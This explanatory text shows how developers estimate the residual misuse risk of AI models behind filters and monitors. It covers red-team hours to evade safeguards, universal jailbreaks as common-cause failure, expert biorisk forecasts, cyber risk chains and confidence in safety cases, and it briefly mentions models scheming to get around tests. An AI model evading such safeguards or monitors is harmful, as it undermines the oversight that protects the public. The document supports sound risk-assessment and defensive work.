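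The running example uses a marginal risk, so *q* must mean the extra chance of success that the model gives an attacker. An attacker blocked by the filter can still use textbooks and search engines, so even a perfect safeguard would only return the risk to its level before deployment.

It is also easy to mistake *s* for the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocks. A filter that blocks 90% of dangerous requests does not stop 90% of attempts, because an attacker can send more than one request. If each request had an independent one in ten chance of getting through, an attacker who sent ten would have a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. The filter would hinder an attack that needs a hundred different answers much more. The 90% figures in the running example are shares of whole attempts, so a developer could not copy them from a filter's test results.

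The inputs usually come from different places:

| Input | Usual sources | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts, *N* | Crime and incident records; expert estimates of how many people have the motive and the means | Attackers who fail or escape notice leave few public records |
| Chance of success, *q* | Tests of the model's capabilities; trials with novices; expert judgement | A test covers only part of what an attack requires |
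| Share stopped, *s* | Red-teaming; error rates of filters | Testers may differ from real attackers |
| Harm, *H* | Past disasters; economic estimates | A few very large events can dominate the average |

The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to build models of this kind. The models combine test data on safeguards with surveys or forecasts of who the attackers are, what resources they have and how long they would persist. Varying the inputs can then show which ones affect the residual risk most.

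*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* applies a similar chain to risk before mitigation, drawing on historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. Suppose AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. The report concludes that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If that average is ten times too high, the increase is 1,200 expected deaths a year, even if both probabilities are right.

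### Two safeguards and common-cause failure

In the running example, the filter and the monitor would each stop 90% of attempts alone. With *r* for the risk before mitigation, the formula for both together is

residual risk = *r* × (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂),

where *s*₁ is the share of attempts that the filter stops and *s*₂ is the share of the remaining attempts that the monitor stops. The developer can use 90% for *s*₂ only if the safeguards fail independently, which means that an attempt that beats the filter is no more likely than any other to beat the monitor. In that case the risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to

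1/1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000.

If the monitor stops only half of what the filter misses, the result is

1/1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 in 100,000.

The residual risk is five times higher, even though each safeguard may stop 90% of attempts when used alone. Out of 1,000 attempts, the filter misses 100 and the monitor misses 100, and the residual risk depends on how many attempts both miss.

| Overlap between the two sets of failures | Attempts that beat both, out of 1,000 | Residual risk a year |
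|---|---|---|
| The monitor stops everything the filter misses | 0 | 0 |
| The safeguards fail independently | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The monitor stops half of what the filter misses | 50 | 5 in 100,000 |
| The monitor stops nothing that the filter misses | 100 | 10 in 100,000 |

Engineers call it common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together for the same reason. An attacker might be skilled enough to beat both the filter and the monitor, or the developer might have built both on the same language model, so that a phrase that gets past one also gets past the other.

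A few such attackers are enough to raise the risk well above what independence would imply. Suppose 47 of the 1,000 attempts use a method that defeats both safeguards, and that the safeguards fail independently for all the others. If each safeguard alone still stops 90% of attempts, about 50 attempts will beat both, as in the table's third row. If the shared method also defeated a third safeguard of the same strength, adding that safeguard would reduce the risk only from 5 to about 4.7 in 100,000. A developer that assumed independence would calculate a fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million.

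### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through an estimate of this kind for a hypothetical developer. It treats a safeguard mainly as a way to slow attackers down. A determined person may eventually get past a filter, so the developer has to estimate how long that would take and how many people would keep trying for that long.

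In their example, an AI assistant could help novices carry out a dangerous project. A novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and an effort counts as an attempt if it lasts more than two weeks. The developer has trained the assistant to refuse harmful requests, and it filters questions and answers, checks users' identities and bans suspicious accounts. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks and updates its defences every 24 hours. It converts red-team effort into risk as follows:

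1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help an attacker would need.
2. Red-teamers try to get the assistant to fulfil the requests. The developer records how long each red-teamer takes and grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from the unprotected assistant.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Actual bans would leave red-teamers less time to search for jailbreaks, so the developer only tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their hours. A second red team tests how hard it is to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust for illegal methods that testers cannot use.
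4. The developer combines and extrapolates the results to estimate the time an attacker needs to evade the safeguards for any given number of requests.
5. It adds that time to the length of the project. An attacker who would have reached a certain chance of success after 20 days now reaches it later.
6. It combines the new timetable with an estimate of how long attackers are willing to persist.

In the notation used here, the last step replaces *q* with an average over attackers of different patience:

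risk = *N* × *H* × ∫ *q*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *q*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days and *f*(*t*) describes how attempts are spread over different lengths. The developer calculates this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the risk that the deployment adds.

To illustrate the conversion with invented numbers, suppose a project needs 100 answers and an attacker can use five a day, so the work takes 20 days with an unprotected assistant. The red team's results imply that evading the safeguards adds 40 days, for a total of 60. Experts judge that half of all attackers would continue for 20 days but only 5% would continue for 60. The safeguards therefore stop nine in ten of the attempts that would have been completed without them, so *s* is 90%. If the experts had judged that 15% would continue for 60 days,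 the same red-team results would give an *s* of 70% and three times the residual risk.

The estimate therefore mixes measurement with judgement:

| Part of the estimate | Basis |
|---|---|
| Time to evade refusals and filters | Measured with red-teamers, then extrapolated |
| Time lost to bans | Measured with a second red team, then adjusted by experts |
| Chance of success with the unprotected assistant | Judged by experts from capability tests |
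| Chance of success without any assistant | Judged by experts |
| Number of attempts and harm per success | Judged by experts |
| How long attackers persist | Judged by experts |
| Risk with the safeguards in place | Calculated from all of the above |

Clymer and colleagues try to make the measured part conservative. The developer hires red-teamers who are better than novices at evading safeguards, pays them for succeeding and makes sure they own no shares in the company. The red-teamers can attempt the requests in any order, so they can start with the easiest, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers at particular stages. If the red-teamers are faster than attackers, the estimate of *s* will be too low and the estimate of risk too high. But hiring skilled red-teamers can't correct a poor guess about the number of attackers or their patience.

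The model also relies on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false, but they think the developer can make all of them conservative. One is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Another is that attackers will make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. Real attackers would probably use the assistant for whatever it still answers and look for the rest elsewhere, so an attempt could take less time than the model predicts.

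Another assumption is that attempts are independent. A universal jailbreak violates this assumption because one person can find it and everyone else can copy it. Clymer and colleagues simulate this case separately. In their simulation, all the safeguards fail at once, and attackers who are partway through a project continue at the speed of someone with an unprotected assistant. With the example settings, the risk exceeds the threshold after about three months. The developer has promised to correct a dangerous deployment within a month, so it would act in time.

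The simulation includes common-cause failure in the safety case, but the case then depends on the developer noticing that the safeguards have failed and being willing to restrict a product that customers are using, as well as on the strength of the safeguards. The three-month figure comes from illustrative settings, and the simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak does not attract more attackers. The argument also requires a slow threat, and Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle harms that an attacker could cause within days.

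They call the whole calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, but they warn against making every input extremely cautious to compensate. A developer whose estimates constantly indicated danger would needlessly restrict useful products, and people might stop taking the estimates seriously.

### Expert forecasts of biological risk

Another approach is to ask people to estimate the final risk directly. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute study, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

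The participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again under various assumptions about what AI could do and which protections were in place. The institute's own summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives these medians for the experts:

| Assumption | Median annual risk |
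|---|---|
| No special assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same as the previous row, with the proposed mitigations | 0.4% |

The study's abstract lists 0.3%, 1.5% and 0.4% one after the other, which makes it look as if the mitigations reduce a risk of 1.5%. But the 1.5% and the 0.4% belong to different scenarios. The correct comparison is between 1.25% and 0.4%, a difference of 0.85 percentage points. That is about two thirds of the total risk, or nearly 90% of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. (These are differences between medians, and the typical expert's own reduction may have been somewhat larger or smaller.)

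The package of mitigations would require leading AI models to be proprietary (developers keep the model files to themselves) and to have safeguards against jailbreaks. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders. A single AI developer can't take credit for the whole reduction, because much of the package depends on governments and other companies. Screening would also hinder attackers who had not used AI, so part of the fall to 0.4% may come from a lower baseline risk.

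These figures are projections at every step. The experts imagined a capability and a set of protections, then estimated how often a very rare event would happen in a future year. Nobody put the protections in place and compared epidemics before and after. The experts' median estimate, that risk would return almost to normal, is evidence of what informed people expect. This is useful when little other evidence is available, but it can't confirm that the protections would work as the experts imagined.

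The participants' other forecasts give some reason for caution. Most participants expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

A later survey found an error in the other direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with access to language models to finish the three main tasks, but only 5.2% did. Of the novices who had only the internet, 6.6% finished them, and the difference between the groups was not statistically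 significant.

Active Site's trial used some models with their biosecurity protections removed, so it measured an input to *q*, the chance of success without safeguards. It tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help novices more. Even so, the trial shows how far a careful forecast of one step can be from the measured result. When Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the forecasters again, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 had fallen only from 0.3% to 0.2%. (This survey also counted outbreaks that caused at least $1 trillion in damage.) The small change may have been reasonable, because laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs.

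A median also doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. In the first round of that survey, a quarter of them put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

### From benchmark scores to cyber risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combine expert judgement with an explicit chain of steps. They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by states, and expressed the risk in dollars of expected damage a year. They split *N* into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, so their chain has four factors:

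risk = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, they divide it into stages with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of the tactics that hackers use. They multiply the chance of completing the first stage by the chance of completing the second given the first, and so on, because an attacker has to complete every stage. This accounts for dependence between the stages in the same way as the calculation with a filter and a monitor.

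Two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws), then link the factors to AI capability. Experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular benchmark task and all the easier ones. For one type of ransomware attack on small companies, each expert had to give 50 estimates, with a range and an explanation for each.

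Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts whom the researchers approached completed that exercise. They made estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. For the other eight kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to produce estimates in the style of five different experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges and multiplied them to produce a distribution of total risk. Each draw took all its values from the same expert, so that one person's consistently high estimates stayed together.

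With the best AI systems of late 2025, risk rose above the baseline in seven of the nine models. It fell in the other two, which cover espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of that fall seems to be an artefact. A few very large values raised the averages of the baseline ranges. The language model often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges, so its averages were lower even where it predicted little real change.

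Human and simulated experts agreed fairly well on probabilities, differing by under 6% on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. Multiplying the factors makes these gaps larger. If the simulated estimates were 70% lower for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage, the total would be about 37 times lower. For the ransomware attack that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times higher than the simulated ones. A few extreme outcomes pulled the human experts' average above the middle half of their distribution.

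Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions. They consider the models more useful for comparing risks and for finding the source of disagreements, since two people who disagree about the total can see which factor they dispute.

For a safety case about mitigations, the most important omission is the safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities, because determined people could still jailbreak leading models. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets this access. That factor would correspond to 1 − *s*, and a developer would have to estimate it by another method, such as the red-teaming of Clymer and colleagues.

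### Attackers who adapt

The three methods leave out different things, and each deals with adaptation only in part.

| Method | Main omissions | Treatment of attackers who adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues: red-team effort | Skilled attackers; harms that take only days | Red-teamers keep searching after release, but attackers do not change what they request |
| Williams and colleagues: direct forecasts | An explicit chain from each safeguard to the final risk | Each forecaster decides how much to allow for it |
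| Murray and colleagues: benchmarks and expert estimates | Safeguards; defenders' responses; entirely new kinds of attack | AI can change the number of attackers and attempts, but the estimates need regular updating as criminals change their methods |

When attackers adapt, several inputs change at once. Attackers may find a way past the filter, which lowers *s*. The Frontier Model Forum recommends tracking safeguards throughout deployment, since their effectiveness can decline as attackers develop new methods. Weaker attackers may also give up while the most capable ones remain, so a filter's success rate against last year's attackers could overstate its success against this year's.

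Other attackers may switch to a different developer's model. If half of the attackers the filter stops get equivalent help elsewhere, the filter prevents only about half as much harm as you would estimate from the number of blocked attempts. If *r* is a marginal risk, it should already exclude harm that attackers could cause with other models, so the developer doesn't need to correct for switching again.

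The inputs can also change together, which a calculation that estimates each one separately tends to leave out. Suppose somebody publishes a way to evade the filter in the running example, and the filter then stops 70% of attempts instead of 90%. The residual risk triples. If news of the method also doubles the number of attempts, the risk rises sixfold, from 1 to 6 in 100,000, even if the monitor still stops 90% of what gets past the filter. If the method also helps attackers evade the monitor, the risk rises further.

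## What happens to the estimate if the projection may be wrong?

The running example's residual risk of 1 in 100,000 a year depends on two 90% estimates, on the filter and the monitor failing independently, and on attackers behaving roughly as the developer expects. If any of these assumptions is false, the true risk could be very different. A developer that enters 1 in 100,000 in its safety case without a correction treats them all as certain.

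### The argument-failure formula

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for this. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument behind the estimate being sound. A catastrophe can happen while the argument is sound or while it is unsound, and these two cases cannot overlap, so their probabilities add up:

P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*).

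The probability of two things both happening is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Reading the vertical bar as "given", this makes the total risk

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A risk assessment gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of a catastrophe if the assessment's argument is sound. Ord and colleagues give the example of an assessment that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and there is a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the original estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

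The risk if the argument is unsound is usually the hardest part to estimate. With a safeguard there is at least a natural starting point, because the developer has already estimated the risk without it. Suppose the developer in the running example is 90% confident in its projection and assumes that the safeguards give no protection if the projection is wrong. The risk is then

0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000 = 10.9 in 100,000,

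or about 1.1 in 10,000 a year. This is roughly eleven times the projected figure.

| Confidence in the projection | Risk a year | Multiple of the projected risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| 99% | 2 in 100,000 | 2 |
| 90% | 10.9 in 100,000 | 11 |
| 50% | 50.5 in 100,000 | 51 |

Assuming no protection may be too pessimistic. If the safeguards still stop half of all attempts when the projection is wrong, the total risk at 90% confidence in the projection is 5.9 in 100,000. But a developer that has misjudged its attackers may also have underestimated the unmitigated risk of 1 in 1,000.

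Ord and colleagues argue that when the estimate is already very low, it matters little that the safeguards might also turn out better than projected. In the running example, the true risk can be at most 1 in 100,000 lower than the projection, but it can easily be 99 in 100,000 higher.

The formula also changes which improvements are worth making. Suppose the developer adds a third safeguard, projected to stop 90% of the remaining attempts. The projected risk falls tenfold, to 1 in a million. But if the developer's confidence in the whole projection is still 90%, the total risk falls only from 10.9 to 10.1 in 100,000. Even if the developer projected that its safeguards would be perfect, a risk of 10 in 100,000 would remain, because the new safeguard relies on the same model of attackers as the old ones.

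Independent evidence helps much more. Suppose an outside team studies the safeguards by a different method. It would endorse a sound projection 99% of the time and an unsound one 9% of the time. If the team endorses the projection, the developer's confidence in it should rise from 90% to 99%, which lowers the estimated total risk to about 2 in 100,000 without any change to the safeguards.

#### How often arguments fail

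Ord and colleagues use retractions as a rough guide to how often scientific papers contain serious errors. One statistical model of biomedical research implied that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do. Serious errors must be more common than that, since many never lead to a retraction.

Their main example is the safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. Some people worried that it might create "strange matter", which could in theory convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk.

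The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a flaw in the analysis, which had relied partly on the Earth's survival of natural collisions of the same kind. Nobody could have observed anything else, since a destroyed planet has no observers. When the researchers corrected for this, they still found that the risk was tiny. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a separate estimate of the risk if the argument fails.

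*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of odds below 1 in 10⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Nobody can be that sure of not having made a mistake. A developer projecting how criminals will respond to a filter has nothing comparable to the well-tested theories that particle physicists could work from, so 90% confidence is not especially cautious.

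### Confidence bounds

Engineers who assess safety-critical software face the same problem. They often measure a protection system, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor, by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it is needed. An assessor may be 99% confident that this probability is below 1 in 1,000, but still has to decide how to treat the 1% chance that it isn't.

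Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, work out the worst case. Suppose an expert has a doubt of *x*, meaning a confidence of 1 − *x*, that the failure probability is no higher than *y*. The most pessimistic belief that fits this statement is that the system fails with probability exactly *y* if the expert is right, and fails every time if the expert is wrong. The overall chance of failure is then

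(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

In the running example, the developer projects that 1 attempt in 100 will beat both safeguards and sees a 10% chance that this projection is wrong, so the bound is 0.1 + 0.01 − 0.001, or 10.9%. Multiplying this by the unmitigated risk of 1 in 1,000 gives 10.9 in 100,000, the same corrected figure as before.

Engineers often deal with doubt by collecting evidence for a strong claim and then relying only on a weaker one. Bloomfield and colleagues show that an expert who argues for a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 in order to rely on 1 in 1,000 must be 99.91% confident in the stronger claim. Relying on 1 in 100,000 would require more than 99.999% confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that anyone would believe an expert who claimed to have it. The developer in the running example needs less confidence because it claims only that its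 safeguards stop 99% of attempts. With the third safeguard, it could justify its original figure of 1 in 100,000 if it were 99.1% confident in the new projection.

The bound is harsh because it uses a single statement of confidence and assumes the worst about everything else. More detailed evidence can make the estimate much less pessimistic. According to *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), 4,602 test demands without a failure support 99% confidence that a system's failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, provided the tests resemble real use and the testers recognise every failure. From that statement of confidence alone, the worst-case bound would give a failure probability of about 1.1%. But an assessor who began by treating every failure probability as equally likely would now expect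 about 1 in 4,600, because the tests make a very unreliable system extremely unlikely. An expert's unsupported statement of 99% confidence does not rule out such a system in the same way.

Without such data, doubt can raise the average failure probability more than people realise. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge the failure probability of a safety system. Three had strong doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that the probability was below 1 in 100, but their stated beliefs implied an average of about 1 in 100 because the small chance of a much worse system raised the average.

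### Adding a second line of argument

Engineers also try to increase confidence in a claim by supporting it in two different ways, which they call a multi-legged argument. If each line of argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are wrong.

Ord and colleagues describe a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider that uses three lines of argument. Several physical theories imply that any tiny black holes would quickly evaporate. If those theories are wrong, stable black holes are still unlikely to lose their electric charge in the way a dangerous scenario requires. If that is wrong too, dense stars live long despite constant cosmic ray strikes, which limits how fast such black holes could grow. Each later argument covers some cases in which the earlier ones fail.

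Adding a second argument helps less if it shares an assumption with the first. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, model a software system that has been formally verified against its specification and has also passed a long series of tests without failure. A faulty specification could undermine both checks, because a team that gets the specification wrong is also likely to misjudge which test results count as failures. In one example, each check alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim. Multiplying the doubts would give 1.4%, but the combined doubt is 4.5%. In another example, the checks leave doubts of 12% and 7.4% separately and 6.2% together, so the weaker check adds little to the stronger one.

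Littlewood and Wright find cases where good results reduce confidence. In one, an assessor who is 99.6% confident in a system sees it pass 17,921 tests without a failure, and is then only 67% confident. Confidence can fall because a perfect record might mean that the testers can't recognise a failure, rather than that the system is excellent. Littlewood and Wright found this example by searching for extreme settings, and they take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs like these.

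Something similar could happen with AI safeguards. If a red team reports no harmful answers after months of attacks, the filter may be very strong, or the people grading the answers may not know what a useful answer looks like. Expert forecasts of the filter's effect would add a second argument, but not an independent one if the experts base their forecasts on the red team's report.

### The break-even condition for an uncertain benefit

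A similar calculation applies to offsetting benefits. Let *m* be the chance that the benefit materialises, *u* the share of it that would not have happened anyway, and *B* its full size, measured in the same units as the risk. The expected benefit of going ahead is these three multiplied together, so it exceeds the added risk *r* only if

*m* × *u* × *B* > *r*.

Dividing both sides by *u* × *B* gives the chance of success that the developer needs:

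*m* > *r* / (*u* × *B*).

If the benefit is three times as large as the risk and would not happen otherwise, its chance of success must be more than one third to outweigh the risk. If half of the benefit would happen anyway, the chance must be more than two thirds. If two thirds or more would happen anyway, even certain success is not enough.

Doubt about safeguards affects this calculation too. Suppose the developer in the running example expects a benefit worth 3 in 100,000 a year. The benefit needs a one in three chance of materialising to offset the projected residual risk of 1 in 100,000. But with only 90% confidence in the safeguards, the risk is 10.9 in 100,000, which even a certain benefit would not offset.

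#### Delay and benefits that add risk

The risk starts on the day the developer deploys the model, but the benefit may take years to arrive. Suppose the deployment lasts five years and the expected benefit is safety research that takes two years to complete and put into use. The risk then lasts for five years and the benefit for three. If the annual benefit is three times the annual risk, the required chance rises from one third to five ninths. If half the benefit would happen anyway, the developer can't break even. Delay may also reduce *u*, because other developers have more time to make the same discovery.

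Some benefits add risk of their own. For example, a technique for finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders once it becomes public. If the benefit brings an additional risk *w* whenever it materialises, the condition becomes

*m* × (*u* × *B* − *w*) > *r*.

Other risks arise even if the benefit never does, such as the risk *a* that a developer adds by speeding up its rivals. With this risk included, the condition is *m* × *u* × *B* > *r* + *a*. The table gives the threshold that the probability of the benefit must exceed when the full benefit is three times the risk.

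| Situation | None of the benefit would happen anyway | Half would happen anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate benefit with no added risk | 33% | 67% |
| Benefit starts after two of five years | 56% | Cannot break even |
| Success adds a further risk equal to *r* | 50% | Cannot break even |
| Deployment adds a further risk equal to *r* either way | 67% | Cannot break even |

#### Irreversible harm

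The break-even condition assumes that a large enough gain can make up for a catastrophe. Many people would reject that assumption for irreversible harm. Ord and colleagues note that people disagree about whether to judge a risk by its expected loss alone or to give extra weight to the worst outcomes. On either view, a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss, so a benefit must at least break even to justify the risk, but breaking even may not be enough.

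The total risk also depends on whether the developer can reverse its decision. In the running example, a 10% chance that the safeguards give no protection adds about 10 in 100,000 a year. If the developer would discover the failure and withdraw the model within six months, this adds about 5 in 100,000 in total. If customers depended on the model so heavily that the developer left it in service for five years, the total would be about 50 in 100,000. A later benefit could not make up for a catastrophe that had already happened, and a severe enough catastrophe might prevent the benefit altogether.

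### Measuring confidence in an AI safety case

The 90% confidence in the running example is invented. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) investigates how a developer could calculate a real figure. The paper uses a published template in which a developer argues that its AI system does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyber misuse. It assesses the template with Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and testing safety cases.

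Assessors using this method first check the logic of the safety case and look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might fail. They then estimate the probability that each of the most basic claims is true, given the evidence, and combine these estimates to find their confidence in the higher-level claims they support.

Barrett and colleagues applied this to a small part of the template. The claim was that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. They assigned illustrative probabilities to three supporting claims:

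- monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day (60%);
- the developer updates its safety case within five more days (90%);
- it takes the system offline within one day of learning that the safety claim is false (80%).

They also assigned probabilities to four claims about the reasoning itself, such as whether the three steps together are enough. Multiplying all seven probabilities gave a confidence of about 20%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts about each claim and subtracts the total from 100%. Here the doubts came to more than 100%, so the confidence was zero.

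To reach 95% confidence in this fragment, all seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ is roughly 0.95. A complete safety case has many more claims, so each would need even stronger support. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very difficult, especially for claims about the future, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system within a day.

#### Sources of the probabilities

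Barrett and colleagues also tested a way to produce the probabilities. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of each other's answers and then revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini, with roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 past forecasting questions, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened.

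The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters was to hold. It gave a 67% chance that developers have incentives not to shut systems down, and 69% that serious attacks may stay undisclosed. It put only one defeater below 60%, that models might scheme to get around the tests. Barrett and colleagues would expect a developer to deal with most of these problems before using such a safety case.

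Across ten runs of the panel, the estimates varied by only a few percentage points. The paper counts this as an advantage over human experts, whose judgements can be hard to reproduce. But the panel's 50 copies of one model have the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

#### Limits of the calculation

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the claims are independent. In practice, the same staff and budget might support both the monitoring and the shutdown, so the two would tend to succeed or fail together. When a safety case needs every claim to be true, this kind of dependence makes it more likely that they all are, whereas dependence between backup safeguards raises the risk. (Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of the method that adds up doubts, but the lower bound holds without it.)

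Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because every extra claim adds some doubt and lowers the total. A developer that spells out ten assumptions will score worse than one that makes the same assumptions silently. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the result to correct for this, but the adjustment is subjective.

A confidence of 20% in the fragment does not mean an 80% chance of harm, because the claim would be false even if the developer took eight days instead of seven, which might make no difference. To estimate the risk, the developer also needs the chance of catastrophe if the claim is false, which is the second half of the argument-failure formula. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether practical methods could ever achieve the confidence needed for catastrophic harms, but they found that making the estimates can improve a safety case because it forces people to look for its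 weak points.

### False precision

Such numbers arguably look more exact than they are. Few people could say whether they are 85% or 95% confident in a projection, but in the running example the choice changes the estimated risk from about 16 to about 6 in 100,000. Executives may also mistake a precise figure for a measurement. Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend caution with absolute probabilities of this kind.

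One alternative is to count the defeaters that assessors have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 8|10 means they have resolved eight out of ten. This avoids inventing a probability, but it doesn't specify how much each resolved defeater should increase confidence, and it counts a trivial problem the same as a fatal one. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends considering the severity of defeaters as well as their number. That makes more sense, but it requires assessors to make the kind of judgement that counting was meant to avoid.

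A developer that leaves out the confidence figure is still judging how likely the projection is to be right. If it reports an estimate of 1 in 100,000 and bases its decision on that number, it has treated the projection as 100% certain. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people have to work with rough and contested probabilities whenever they can't avoid a choice, since doing nothing is also a choice.

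Bishop and colleagues describe how this problem arose with the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Its software protection system was originally required to have a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. After a safety review of the whole plant, regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 instead, and later testing supported that figure. But it was never clear how confident the assessors were in either number, how confident they needed to be, or what they did about the remaining doubt.

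A developer can avoid much of the false precision by calculating the confidence it would need, and then asking whether anyone can defend that figure. Let *k* be the confidence in the projection, *e* the projected residual risk and *r* the risk without safeguards. The total risk stays within a limit *L* if

*k* × *e* + (1 − *k*) × *r* ≤ *L*,

which means that

*k* ≥ (*r* − *L*) / (*r* − *e*).

With a limit of 5 in 100,000, the developer in the running example needs to be at least 96% confident. Assessors who disagree about whether their confidence is 80% or 90% can still agree that it is too low. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for the simplifications in a safety case, which have to be "true enough" for the decision at hand. A rough estimate passes if the remaining error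 would not change the decision.

This calculation works only if the developer has set a numerical limit *L* in advance.

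## How can a projection be checked before it is relied on?

In the running example, the developer needs at least 96% confidence in its projection to stay within a limit of 5 in 100,000 a year. Stating that confidence in the safety case gives others no reason to share it. Before deployment, the developer can look for evidence by comparing the projection with data, attacking the safeguards, varying the inputs to the calculation, and asking outsiders to examine the argument.

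### Credibility assessment

Engineers face a similar problem when they rely on a computer simulation of something they can't test directly, such as how an implant will wear over twenty years inside a patient. They use the term credibility for how far people should trust a projection when making a particular decision. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a credibility standard for simulations of medical devices, in 2018. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a similar approach in its November 2023 guidance for companies that submit simulations as evidence about their devices. NASA published a standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in 2008, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

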